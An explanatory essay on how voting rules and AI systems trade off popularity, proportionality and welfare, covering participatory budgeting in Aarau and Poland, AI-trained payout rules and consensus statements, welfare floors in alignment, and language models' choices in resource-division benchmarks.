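Most evidence on real ballots comes from calculating what other rules would have funded in past votes. Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026) did this in *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* for 313 votes with at least 20 projects each. On average, the Method of Equal Shares spent only 62% of the budget before a second step, or 95% when they raised the voters' shares.

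They also tested each result for proportionality. A result fails if a group of voters all approve some unfunded project and, even with that project added, the funded projects each of them approves would cost no more than the group's share of the budget. The greedy rule passed in most of the votes. Popular projects in a typical city vote apparently appeal to enough different people that ignoring representation does little harm. This fits the simulations and suggests that the worst-case elections are rare. But the test may also be too easy, and a high average pass rate doesn't help a minority in a city where the rule fails.

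Baychkov and colleagues then combined the two rules, using the greedy rule to spend the first part of the budget and the Method of Equal Shares to spend the rest. In the second stage, voters are treated as if they had already paid for the projects they approve that were funded in the first. Germany and Scotland similarly use extra seats to correct the disproportionate results of local contests.

In the ten-voter example, suppose the greedy rule allocates the first 60 units. Project 1 is too expensive, so the rule funds project 2. This uses up the shares of voters a to e, and the other five voters split the remaining 40 units, getting 8 each. The supporters of project 4 can afford it, and the last 20 units go to project 5 in the second step. The result is the combination that leaves nobody out. If the greedy rule allocates the first 70 units instead, it can fund project 1, and the outcome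 is the same as under the greedy rule alone.

In the real votes, failures of proportionality became noticeably more common only when the greedy rule controlled at least 80% of the budget. Mixtures that gave it 60% to 90% offered the best combinations of total utility and proportionality. This success is partly an artefact of splitting the budget in two, which makes very expensive projects harder to fund and by itself raises the proportionality scores. Still, a city may be able to protect minorities reasonably well by reserving 20% or 40% of its budget for a proportional rule.

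Officials can adjust representation with a single number, the greedy share, much as they can adjust fairness with ε. The recounts show what a city gives up at each setting, but the choice still depends on how much the city values representation.

### Aarau and two Polish towns

In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau used the Method of Equal Shares for its first participatory budget. Residents proposed 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* puts the budget at 50,000 Swiss francs. Two Polish towns, Świecie and Wieliczka, also used the method that year. In *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025), Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues compared the results in all three places with what the greedy rule would have funded. They helped design the Aarau vote and clearly favour the method.

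| | Aarau | Świecie | Wieliczka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on the ballot | 33 | 22 | 64 |
| Winners under the Method of Equal Shares | 17 | 17 | 30 |
| Winners under the greedy rule | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Popular project that lost: rank | Third | Second | Second |
| Its share of voters | 33.6% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| Its share of the budget | 40% | 36.6% | 10% |

The last two rows explain why these projects lost. Aarau's third most popular project, a "Wild bees' paradise", had the support of about a third of the voters, who therefore controlled about a third of the money. It would have cost 40% of the budget, so they couldn't have paid for it even by giving up everything else they wanted. The same was true of the losing projects in Poland. (Aarau's points and its second step make the exact calculation more complicated.)

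Dropping expensive projects freed money for cheaper ones elsewhere. Five of Aarau's districts had more winning projects than they would have under the greedy rule, and none had fewer. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the greedy rule would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district.

Pournaras and colleagues also report that the method represented voters better, measured by how many of each voter's chosen projects won. This rose from 61% to 80% in Świecie and from 61% to 71% in Wieliczka. But any rule that funds many cheap projects tends to score well on this measure. As in the ten-voter example, counting money instead of projects could rank the rules differently.

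The comparison also applies both rules to the same projects and votes, which the rule Aarau used had probably influenced. The city told residents in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes to win, and the average proposal cost 14% of the budget, about half the typical share in earlier votes elsewhere. If Aarau had announced the greedy rule instead, people might have proposed larger projects and voted differently, so the number of winners might not have been seven.

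### Which outcome voters judged fair

Pournaras and colleagues surveyed Aarau's residents before and after the vote and showed them what each rule would fund. The share who preferred the Method of Equal Shares rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought it the fairer of the two rose from 45% to 89%. A fuller explanation of how the method works added only about 5% to the shift, so most people seem to have been judging the results. Many of those who changed their minds had lost under the new rule, so self-interest is unlikely to explain their change.

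These are large changes, but the survey can't show which feature of the outcome people found fair. They may have approved of proportionality, or simply preferred 17 winners to seven. They had also just taken part in a campaign in which the city promoted the method. No comparable group was asked the same questions after a vote under the greedy rule.

In the same project, however, only 41% of voters considered it fair that the method makes it hard to fund popular projects, though about 56% said they understood why it does. So people may like the overall result but object to the sacrifice it requires. Income surveys show a similar gap between how people compare whole societies and how they judge taking money from a particular person.

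Some voters moved towards the greedy rule instead, and they were more likely to support the bee project. Pournaras and colleagues associate voters who moved the other way with altruism, and these voters with mistrust and self-interest. That reading is unfair to some of them, because a person can believe, without being selfish, that a project chosen by a third of voters should beat projects with much less support.

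### Whether small projects crowd out better ones

Seven projects that include some large ones may do as much good as seventeen small ones. A wetland or a sports hall may be useful only if the city builds all of it, and a rule that spreads money across groups of voters may never fund one. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (Boehmer, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a version of this worry by giving each candidate or project a quality score that doesn't depend on its popularity.

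In the worst case, adapted here to five voters and five places, one voter approves five excellent projects of quality 1. The other four voters each approve one different poor project of quality, say, 0.1. Justified representation forces the group to choose all four poor projects, so total quality falls from 5 to 1.4. With k places, it can fall by nearly a factor of k.

Their remedy is to make a group's claim depend on quality. A group supporting a project half as good as the best must be twice as large to claim a place for it. There is always a selection that meets this weaker requirement and keeps at least three quarters of the highest possible quality. In the example, though, the four voters lose their claims, and one person's favourites take all five places.

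The remedy also gives power to whoever sets the quality scores. That power is easiest to defend when quality means the chance that the city can complete the project, since many cities already have staff check proposals for cost and legality. It is harder to defend when quality means merit, because minorities often want things that officials consider unimportant, and representation is supposed to protect them from that judgement.

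Supporters of the Method of Equal Shares reply that it doesn't forbid expensive projects, and that one costing 40% of the budget can win if enough voters support it. They add that small projects can together reach more people than a large one does. In Aarau, Pournaras and colleagues counted 75% of voters as represented by the cheaper projects that replaced the bee project and a children's studio, and 50% as represented by those two together. Supporters also point out that a city can keep room for large projects by letting the greedy rule spend part of the money first.

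None of this shows that the cheaper projects did more good. By the end of 2024, residents had carried out nine of Aarau's 17 winning projects, five had extensions, and three had failed, mainly because of feasibility and cost. These results address the narrower concern that so many projects would be unmanageable. To test the criticism itself, researchers would have to measure how much residents benefited from the finished projects and compare that with the benefits in similar towns that funded a few large ones.

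### What a budget vote can reveal about the balance

In each of these votes, the city chose its rule before anyone cast a ballot. The ballots record which projects people wanted, but not how much popularity they would give up for representation. The same Aarau ballots produce 17 winners under one rule and seven under the other. An analyst who tried to infer the residents' preferred balance from the 17 winners would only recover the rule the organisers had chosen.

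The decision to adopt a rule is better evidence of values, but only of the values of the people who made it. In Aarau, academics who favoured proportionality worked with a city government willing to try it. Their choice shows that officials will accept losing some popular projects in a small experimental budget, but not how the public would balance proportionality against funding popular projects, or what the same officials would do with the school budget.

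The ballots can show what a particular place would give up for representation. Where the greedy result is already proportional, people who disagree about the principle can still agree on the outcome. If the two rules give different results, residents could see what they would give up for each increase in representation. A city could recount its last vote with several greedy shares, show residents the resulting lists and ask which they prefer. It could include pairs of lists with the same number of winners, to separate a preference for proportionality from a preference for longer lists.

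Even then, a majority's answer would need careful interpretation because it might reflect self-interest. In the first example, the 60 voters approve of five winners if the committee ignores representation, but only three if it is fully proportional. If they were self-interested, they would vote against the guarantee in the very situation it was designed for. Asking people before they know which projects are popular would reduce this problem, though members of a permanent minority usually already know they are in the minority.

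## AI systems trained on a group's judgements

The organisers in Aarau chose the voting rule, so residents could only decide which projects won under it. AI researchers have tried to give people's judgements more influence. Some have trained a system to find a rule that people would vote for. Others have built a model of each stakeholder's views and combined the models' outputs, or written a formula for the group's welfare and trained a system to maximise it. Each method leaves a different part of the trade-off to the designers.

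### A payout rule trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the version of the game. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a payout rule divides it among the players.

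The total is highest when everyone contributes everything, but the payout rule affects how much people contribute. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each poorer player puts in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Payout rule | Richer player's payout | Each poorer player's payout | Richer player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
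| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A richer player who contributed nothing would keep all 10 coins and, under equal shares, also collect 2.4 from the fund. Only the second rule makes contributing worthwhile for this player, but it also leaves the players most unequal. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal shares. Under the third rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the richer player didn't.

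To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people's play in pilot games with more than 4,000 participants. Simulated voters compared their payouts under two rules and voted for one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to raise its score, to find the payout rule that won the most simulated votes. During training, it competed against the third rule in the table, which had won a simulated tournament among 100 conventional rules.

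New groups of four people then played for money under the trained rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final set of rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

| Rival rule | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
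| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |
| People trained and paid to win votes | 63.3% |

The trained rule mostly pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, which favours the poorer players. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal versions, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins each, it won 47.4% of the votes and did no better than the third rule.

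The best predictor of a vote was the player's own payout relative to their own coins, and statistical models that included inequality or other players' payouts fitted less well, so the votes should not be read as judgements about fairness. Koster and colleagues built the simulated voters accordingly, so an extra coin counted five times as much to a player with 2 coins as to a player with 10. This weighting alone pushes the trained rule towards favouring the poor, as does having three poorer players for every richer one. With three rich players and one poor one, the same method could have favoured the rich. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on majority votes could neglect minorities.

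The richer player had some protection in this game because they could stop contributing. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the poorer three, but real richer players soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up worse off, and the rule lost the vote. A minority with nothing to withhold wouldn't have this protection.

The system learned the payout rule, while its designers fixed majority support as the goal and decided who played. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that doesn't train against rivals the researchers picked. It starts from a random rule, collects votes on two versions, trains a new rule on those votes and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules devised by people. The successor still depends on which groups the researchers sample and how they combine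 the votes.

Tacchetti and colleagues also describe the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The trade-off between the two came entirely from this formula, without asking anyone for their judgement. Its tax rates were above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that such taxes would be politically acceptable.

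### Models that vote for the people they describe

Lee, Psomas and Procaccia (2019) asked people to judge what an organisation should do, which is closer to the question of how a group should trade off its aims. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. According to *Social Choice and AI*, a set of lecture slides, the participants were three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. The participants considered possible recipients that differed in features such as poverty, distance and the time since their last donation.

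The researchers built a model of each person's priorities from their answers. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. A voting rule, such as the Borda score, combines the rankings into a recommendation. *WeBuildAI*, the paper that presents the method, reports that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved the perceived fairness of the process.

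Each model represents how one person balances equity against efficiency, for example how much further they think a driver should travel to reach a poorer neighbourhood. The designers cannot learn from the data how much each person's view should count. Suppose all the recipients and employees would send a donation to a distant, poorer organisation, and all the donors and volunteers would send it to a nearby one. The nearby organisation would win 12 votes to 11. If the researchers had recruited two more recipients, it would have lost 13 to 12, even though nobody had changed their mind. The designers can avoid this by giving each group a fixed share of the vote, but someone still has to choose the shares.

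Another objection is that the questions limit what people can say. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A parent who ranks the available schools can't say that there should be more good ones. Similarly, a volunteer who compares two recipients can't say that the charity should raise money for another van. The method learns how people would divide existing resources, given the options and features that the designers list.

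### Statements that a divided group can accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) applied welfare functions to written opinions. Members of small groups in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement, and a second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft. The system treated these predictions as utilities, combined them into a score for each draft using a power mean, and showed the group the highest-scoring one.

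The choice of ε can change which draft wins. Suppose the predicted agreement of four people, on a scale from 1 to 7, is (6, 6, 6, 1) for one draft and (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4) for another. If ε = 0, the first draft wins because its average score is higher (4.75 against 4.38). If ε = 1, the second wins because the product of its scores is higher (364.5 against 216).

Bakker and colleagues trained the system on a range of ε values but reported their main results for ε = 0. Participants preferred its statements to those of a language model without this training more than 70% of the time. When the researchers tested other values, they found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the least satisfied member's agreement.

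ε may still matter despite this result. All 16 drafts were attempts at consensus, so perhaps few groups faced a choice like the one above, and most values of ε picked the same draft. Errors in the predicted agreement could also have hidden a difference. Including people's views had a clearer effect. Members were more likely to disagree with the result when the system secretly ignored their opinions.

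Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. A model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked voting rule, which has no ε and gives each member an equal vote, picks the winner. They chose a rule that near-copies of a draft can't distort, unlike the Borda score. Group members then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner in private and vote again on revised versions.

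In tests with more than 5,700 people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but weren't professionals. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the article's summary lists perceived fairness among the system's advantages.

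To measure how much influence minorities had, Tessler and colleagues used a language tool to score how strongly every opinion and statement agreed or disagreed with a proposal. They estimated the mixture of majority and minority opinion that best matched each statement's score. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinion had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

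The minority's extra weight probably comes from the round of criticism, not the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority objects and the revision takes its objections into account. People's own views, however, tended to move towards the majority. Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that people moved because they had seen more statements on the majority's side, so persuasion is a plausible explanation. Still, a minority can lose supporters in a process that gives its words extra weight.

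An average weight of 0.36 also doesn't guarantee that a minority gets anything from a consensus statement. Under justified representation, every large enough group can claim a seat, but a minority that gets nothing from a consensus statement has no comparable claim. The designers chose equal votes and broad endorsement as the goal, and the system learned only what each person was likely to endorse.

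The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that such systems have had many demonstrations but few empirical tests. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another, and *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the system in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate.

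### How a floor on everyone's welfare works

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to choose the welfare consequences first and then find the model that produces them. The paper considers a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney or two replies to a user. The analyst already has an estimate of everyone's preferences and must combine them.

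1. **Describe the choice.** Each option has numerical features, such as a reply's length. Subtracting the second option's features from the first's gives a list of differences, α.
2. **Describe the person.** As in Ge and colleagues' model, person n has a list of weights on the features, θₙ. Their gain from the first option instead of the second is α · θₙ, the weighted sum of the differences.
3. **Compare the system with a coin toss.** If the system picks the first option with probability P, person n gains (P − ½) × (α · θₙ) on that choice.
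4. **Average over all the choices the system will face.** Person n's weights are the same in every choice, so they can come outside the average:

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ, where ψ = the average of (P − ½) × α

The list ψ is the system's impact vector. It has one number per feature and contains everything about the system that affects anyone's welfare. Welfare is linear in ψ, so an impact vector halfway between two others gives each person a welfare halfway between what those two would give them. Welfare is not linear in a model's internal parameters, which makes it hard to predict how changing them will affect people.

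Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, like a polygon in many dimensions, and that each vector inside it corresponds to only one setting of the model, apart from changes that don't affect the model's choices. A designer can therefore pick a vector inside the shape and work back to a model that produces it.

Suppose a chatbot has two users, Ann and Ben. Half of its choices are between a long and a short reply. Ann gains 12 from a long reply instead of a short one, and Ben loses 8. The other half are between a clear and an unclear reply, and both users gain 4 from the clear one. If the chatbot always chooses long over short and clear over unclear, the impact vector is (¼, ¼). Ann's welfare is 12/4 + 4/4 = 4 and Ben's is −8/4 + 4/4 = −1, so Ben would be better off if the chatbot made every choice by tossing a coin. This policy still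 maximizes average welfare.

A floor requires everyone's welfare to reach some minimum. Because welfare is linear in ψ, each person's floor makes a straight cut through the shape and removes the part where that person's welfare is below the minimum. The designer then maximises average welfare over what remains, which is a standard linear programming problem.

| Floor | How often the chatbot picks the long reply | Ann | Ben | Average |
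|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No policy can meet a floor above 1 for both users, so the last row is also the maximin policy. The chatbot meets each floor by sometimes giving Ben the short reply.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result always maximises some weighted sum, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. Here Ben's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while Ann's stays at 0.5. The extra 0.25 is also the amount by which the average falls for each unit the floor rises. In a large group, a higher floor protects more people, and each further unit lowers the average by at least as much as the one before.

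The equivalence also means that nobody could tell from this chatbot's behaviour whether its designers had set a floor or given Ben more weight. The same problem arose in the earlier example of the official who picked policy B.

### What happened on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of human choices. Respondents chose between patients to receive a kidney, between recipients of donated food (the WeBuildAI data), between chatbot replies, and between groups of characters in trolley problems, where a vehicle will kill one group or the other.

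In the chatbot data, which cover 2,387 people, maximising average welfare left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. So did standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. Welfare floors removed these losses by construction, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of this reduction was due to a small number of people with unusual tastes, and everyone else would gain if one of them left the group.

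This gives a few people a lot of influence, which is the purpose of a floor if the system really would harm them. But the estimates of their tastes may be partly wrong. The chatbot data contain about 57 comparisons per person. When the researchers estimated people's effects on one another from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some of the people who appear to need protection might not after another round of questions.

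In the other three datasets, a respondent's "welfare" is how well the system's decisions match their views. Respondents in the kidney study weren't the patients, and those who judged trolley problems were in no danger. A floor on each respondent's welfare therefore guarantees them all some say in the decisions, but it doesn't directly help the worst-off patient. This makes it closer to representation than to fairness as defined here.

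The method also assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a more flexible formula, in which the value of a feature can rise or fall as there is more of it. This formula predicted people's choices better only in the kidney data, where a designer who used the weighted sum instead would lose about 1% of the achievable welfare.

The system learns people's preferences, and the designers choose everything else: ε = 0, the personal weights and the floors. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up welfare, so someone who rejects one of its premises has no reason to accept the sum. They couldn't easily replace the sum with a power mean, because welfare is measured relative to a coin toss and can be negative. Wojtowicz and colleagues recognise that these settings give power to whoever chooses them, but reply that ordinary RLHF involves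 the same kind of choice, made less visibly by selecting the people who label the data.

### Who gains by exaggerating

So far everyone has reported their preferences honestly. Suppose Ben claims to lose 16 from a long reply instead of 8. The total now appears to favour short replies, so without a floor the chatbot always gives them. Ben's true welfare rises from −1 to 3, while Ann's falls from 4 to −2. With a floor of 0, Ben still gains by exaggerating, but only from 0 to about 1.67, because the floor stops Ann's welfare from falling below 0.

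Ann could exaggerate too, and the chatbot would then serve whoever made the larger claim. Any rule that adds up reported intensities has this weakness. Tacchetti and colleagues raise a similar worry about systems such as Democratic AI, where people who know their behaviour will train a rule may act differently to influence the result.

People who label data for RLHF show how strongly they prefer one kind of reply only through how consistently they choose it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that someone who slightly prefers long replies gains by picking them more often than their real preference justifies, and that the gain keeps growing as their answers become more consistent.

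If everyone answers with complete consistency, nobody can exaggerate any further. The trained system then behaves as if, for each choice, it drew one labeller at random and did what that person wanted. Economists call this a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof, which means that nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Your report matters only when the system draws you, and then you want it to know your real preference. (The group that gained earlier by claiming to prefer B to A faced a different system, which always gave the response with the highest Borda score.)

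A random dictatorship uses no information about how much people care. In the example, it gives long replies half the time and clear ones always, so Ann and Ben each get 1. The average is 1 instead of 1.5, a loss of a third. The loss can be much larger. If 99 people gain 1 from an option and one person loses 1,000, the rule picks that option 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove there is no limit to the share of achievable welfare a random dictatorship can lose.

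They also measured the loss in the four datasets:

| Choices | Average gap between majority and minority, in percentage points | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot replies | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% |

The more people agree, the less it matters whose preference the system follows. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited, and none comes near the worst case, but 42% is a large loss to accept for honest reporting. Welfare did vary less between people under the random dictatorship than under RLHF or the policy with the highest average, though some people in the chatbot data still did worse than under a coin toss.

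Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely people are to misreport. Paid labellers who rate replies for strangers have little reason to exaggerate, while a charity's recipients have much more, because their own deliveries depend on the answers. Deciding each question by a separate majority vote is also strategyproof, but it too ignores how strongly people feel.

### Whose feedback to pay for

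Human judgements are expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use a language model to predict what each person would prefer, while asking real people only some of the questions. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) treats the choice of whom to ask as a welfare problem of its own.

They define a person's utility as the accuracy of the training data about that person. It equals 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions, and a question that the person has answered counts as having no error. The method then asks the questions that add most to social welfare. The value of a question is approximately

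expected reduction in error × personal weight × (current utility + 0.5)^(−ε)

For example, take two people with utilities of 0.9 and 0.7. With ε = 6, the strongest setting in the main experiments, a question to the second person is worth (1.4/1.2)^6, or about 2.5, times as much as an equally informative question to the first. Without the added 0.5, the ratio would be about 4.5. As in the health surveys, the meaning of ε depends on where the scale starts.

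Ding and colleagues tested the method on fictional user profiles with artificial preferences and on survey answers from four regions. When it could collect 20% of the human answers, the method made the data more accurate on average, for the tenth of people with the least accurate data, and for a target group whose members counted double. They then trained language models on data from four collections of fictional users. These models closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI predictions alone and training on all the true answers.

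Choosing whom to ask therefore lets a developer learn a lot on a limited budget, at least about fictional users. Ding and colleagues set ε = 6 and the double weight themselves rather than learning these priorities from the data, and they picked the target group at random to test the method. A real developer would have to decide which users deserve extra attention. Higher utility also means only that the data describe a person more accurately, so a developer could know a minority's preferences perfectly and still train a model that follows the majority.

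The method also has to estimate where the main model's predictions are wrong before anyone has answered, which it does by comparing them with those of three other language models. Suppose the main model gives an 80% chance that a person will prefer a certain reply. If the others put the chance at 50% on average, the expected squared error is 0.34 and the question looks worth asking. If they put it at 90%, the expected error is only 0.10, so the method will probably use its limited questions elsewhere. But if the person dislikes the reply, the true error is 0.64. When all the models are wrong about a person in the same way, that person will look well represented and the method will tend not to ask them.

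## How language models divide resources when left to choose

Developers who train a system on a group's judgements have to specify a formula or a voting rule. Someone who asks a chatbot to share out a budget usually specifies neither, so the model supplies the trade-off. In an example about library funding in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), one of a language model's answers supports equal access for all branches because it promotes social justice. Another suggests that giving the money to the busiest branches could be morally justified because it serves more users. A council that saw only one of these answers might not realise that the model had made a choice for it.

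*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a model has a cultural location even though it has no class, race or family, so its default way of dividing resources isn't automatically neutral. Many organisations may also use the same model and so divide resources by the same default.

### A mayor with twelve workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested such defaults in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* by having a language model play the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigns maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to twelve workers, which are smaller language models. A worker earns a commission for every task it receives, solved or not, so the number of tasks is used as the measure of its welfare. After each assignment, the mayor sees every worker's record, the town's return so far and the Gini coefficient, and can give a failed task to another worker. The researchers grouped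 the tasks into 63 sequences, and the same workers tend to do well throughout each sequence. Relying on the best workers therefore raises the return but leaves the others with little.

The return is the number of solved tasks relative to their computing cost. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the workers' task counts, and the overall score is equality times the return. Because the return measures the town's output rather than the workers' total utility, the results can't be converted into a value of ε. The mayor is told to assign work "fairly and efficiently" but not how to balance the two.

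Shi and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025, most of which newer ones have since replaced. They also tried some simple rules:

| Who assigns the work | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (most equal model) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
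| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

(The scores differ slightly from the products of the two columns, presumably because each is an average over many sequences.)

All 20 models spread the work less equally than random choice did, and 15 of them had a lower overall score. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian. The results only partly support this, because a mayor who cared only about the return could have reached 122, and no model got above 70. Grok 4 had a lower return and a less equal split than a rule that gave each task to whoever had had the fewest.

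Part of the reason is that the mayor starts with each worker's results on standard tests, and several models kept relying on them after better evidence came in. The number of tasks that Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with those test results and only 0.26 with the worker's actual return. A model that assigns tasks this way can produce an unequal and unproductive result even if it has no preference about equality.

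Small changes to the instructions also shifted the balance between equality and return. In ten models, a warning that an unfair mayor risked dismissal raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6.3. A promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position raised equality by the same amount, while appeals to justice or shared values raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, with equality rising by 0.23 under the threat of dismissal.

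Limiting explanations to one sentence made eight of nine models divide resources less equally. Shi and colleagues infer that models become more utilitarian when they think less, but the return rose in only five of the nine. Hunyuan-TurboS also divided resources less equally, but its return fell from 69 to 47, which looks more like worse decisions than a change of priorities.

### Equal splits that models failed to find

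An earlier comparison with people has the same ambiguity. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models division problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in 2007. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded. In one problem, three people share three objects and 5 units of money, and the objects have these values to them:

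| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets object 1, the second gets object 2 and the money, and the third gets object 3, everyone has 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total is 140, but it requires giving the third person two objects and the first person none. The equal split is the best option for any ε above about 0.1, and most human estimates of ε are higher than that.

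About 55% of people proposed the equal split. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. In another problem, without money, 32.6% of people chose the equal split. GPT-4o chose it in 1% of its answers, and the other models never did.

GPT-4o's and Claude's failures to choose equal splits were at least partly mistakes, rather than signs of indifference to inequality. When Hosseini and Khanna listed several divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o picked the equal split more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. When the models had to devise a division themselves, they tended to hand out objects one by one to whoever valued them highly, although finding an equal split requires checking combinations. Their explanations also often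 compared values incorrectly. Even when the prompt said that the model cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17% of the time, and the others did much worse.

### Separating priorities from errors

Mistakes can make a model's concern for equality look weaker than it is. Suppose a model scores a division between two people by taking half the average payoff and subtracting half the gap between them. Payoffs of (7, 7) score 3.5, and payoffs of (12, 4) score 0. If the model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it picks the equal division 97% of the time. If it also answers at random 60% of the time, perhaps because it loses track of the rules, it picks the equal division only 69% of the time overall. An analyst who overlooks the random answers will conclude that the model puts a weight of about 0.2 on the gap, instead of 0.5.

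More varied questions can reveal the error. As the unequal option gets worse, a model with a weak concern for equality rejects it more often, but a model that answers 60% of questions at random will still pick it about 30% of the time, however bad it gets.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) built a method on this principle in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026. They assume that a model scores outcomes as follows:

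score = money weight × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − equality weight × payoff gap + environment weight × environmental outcome

The number a is 0 for a model that values only its own payoff and 1 for one that values only its partner's. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1, and a negative equality weight means the model prefers a wider gap. The equality weight penalises a gap of 10 equally whether the two players are rich or poor, so it is not an ε.

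The method estimates these weights together with any tendency of the model to choose inconsistently, answer at random, repeat its last move, plan only one step ahead or give too little weight to later rounds. Abels and colleagues had each model play three games with a scripted partner and gave the partner's rule in the prompt. In one game the players pay into a shared fund, in another they pay to avert a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of them ten times each to measure how consistent their choices were. The models also took fifteen one-off choice tests, mostly adapted from research on people.

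The models were Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, in versions with around 30 billion parameters. Without instructions about what to value, they gave these results:

| | One-off tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Equality weight | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Share of the money weight on the partner's payoff (a) | About half | Near 0 |
| Environment weight | High | Lower, sometimes near 0 |

Allowing for errors therefore didn't reveal any concern for equality. But a model that gives equality no weight can still behave in very different ways. As far as money was concerned, the models acted like utilitarians in the tests, counting both payoffs about equally, and like self-interested players in the games.

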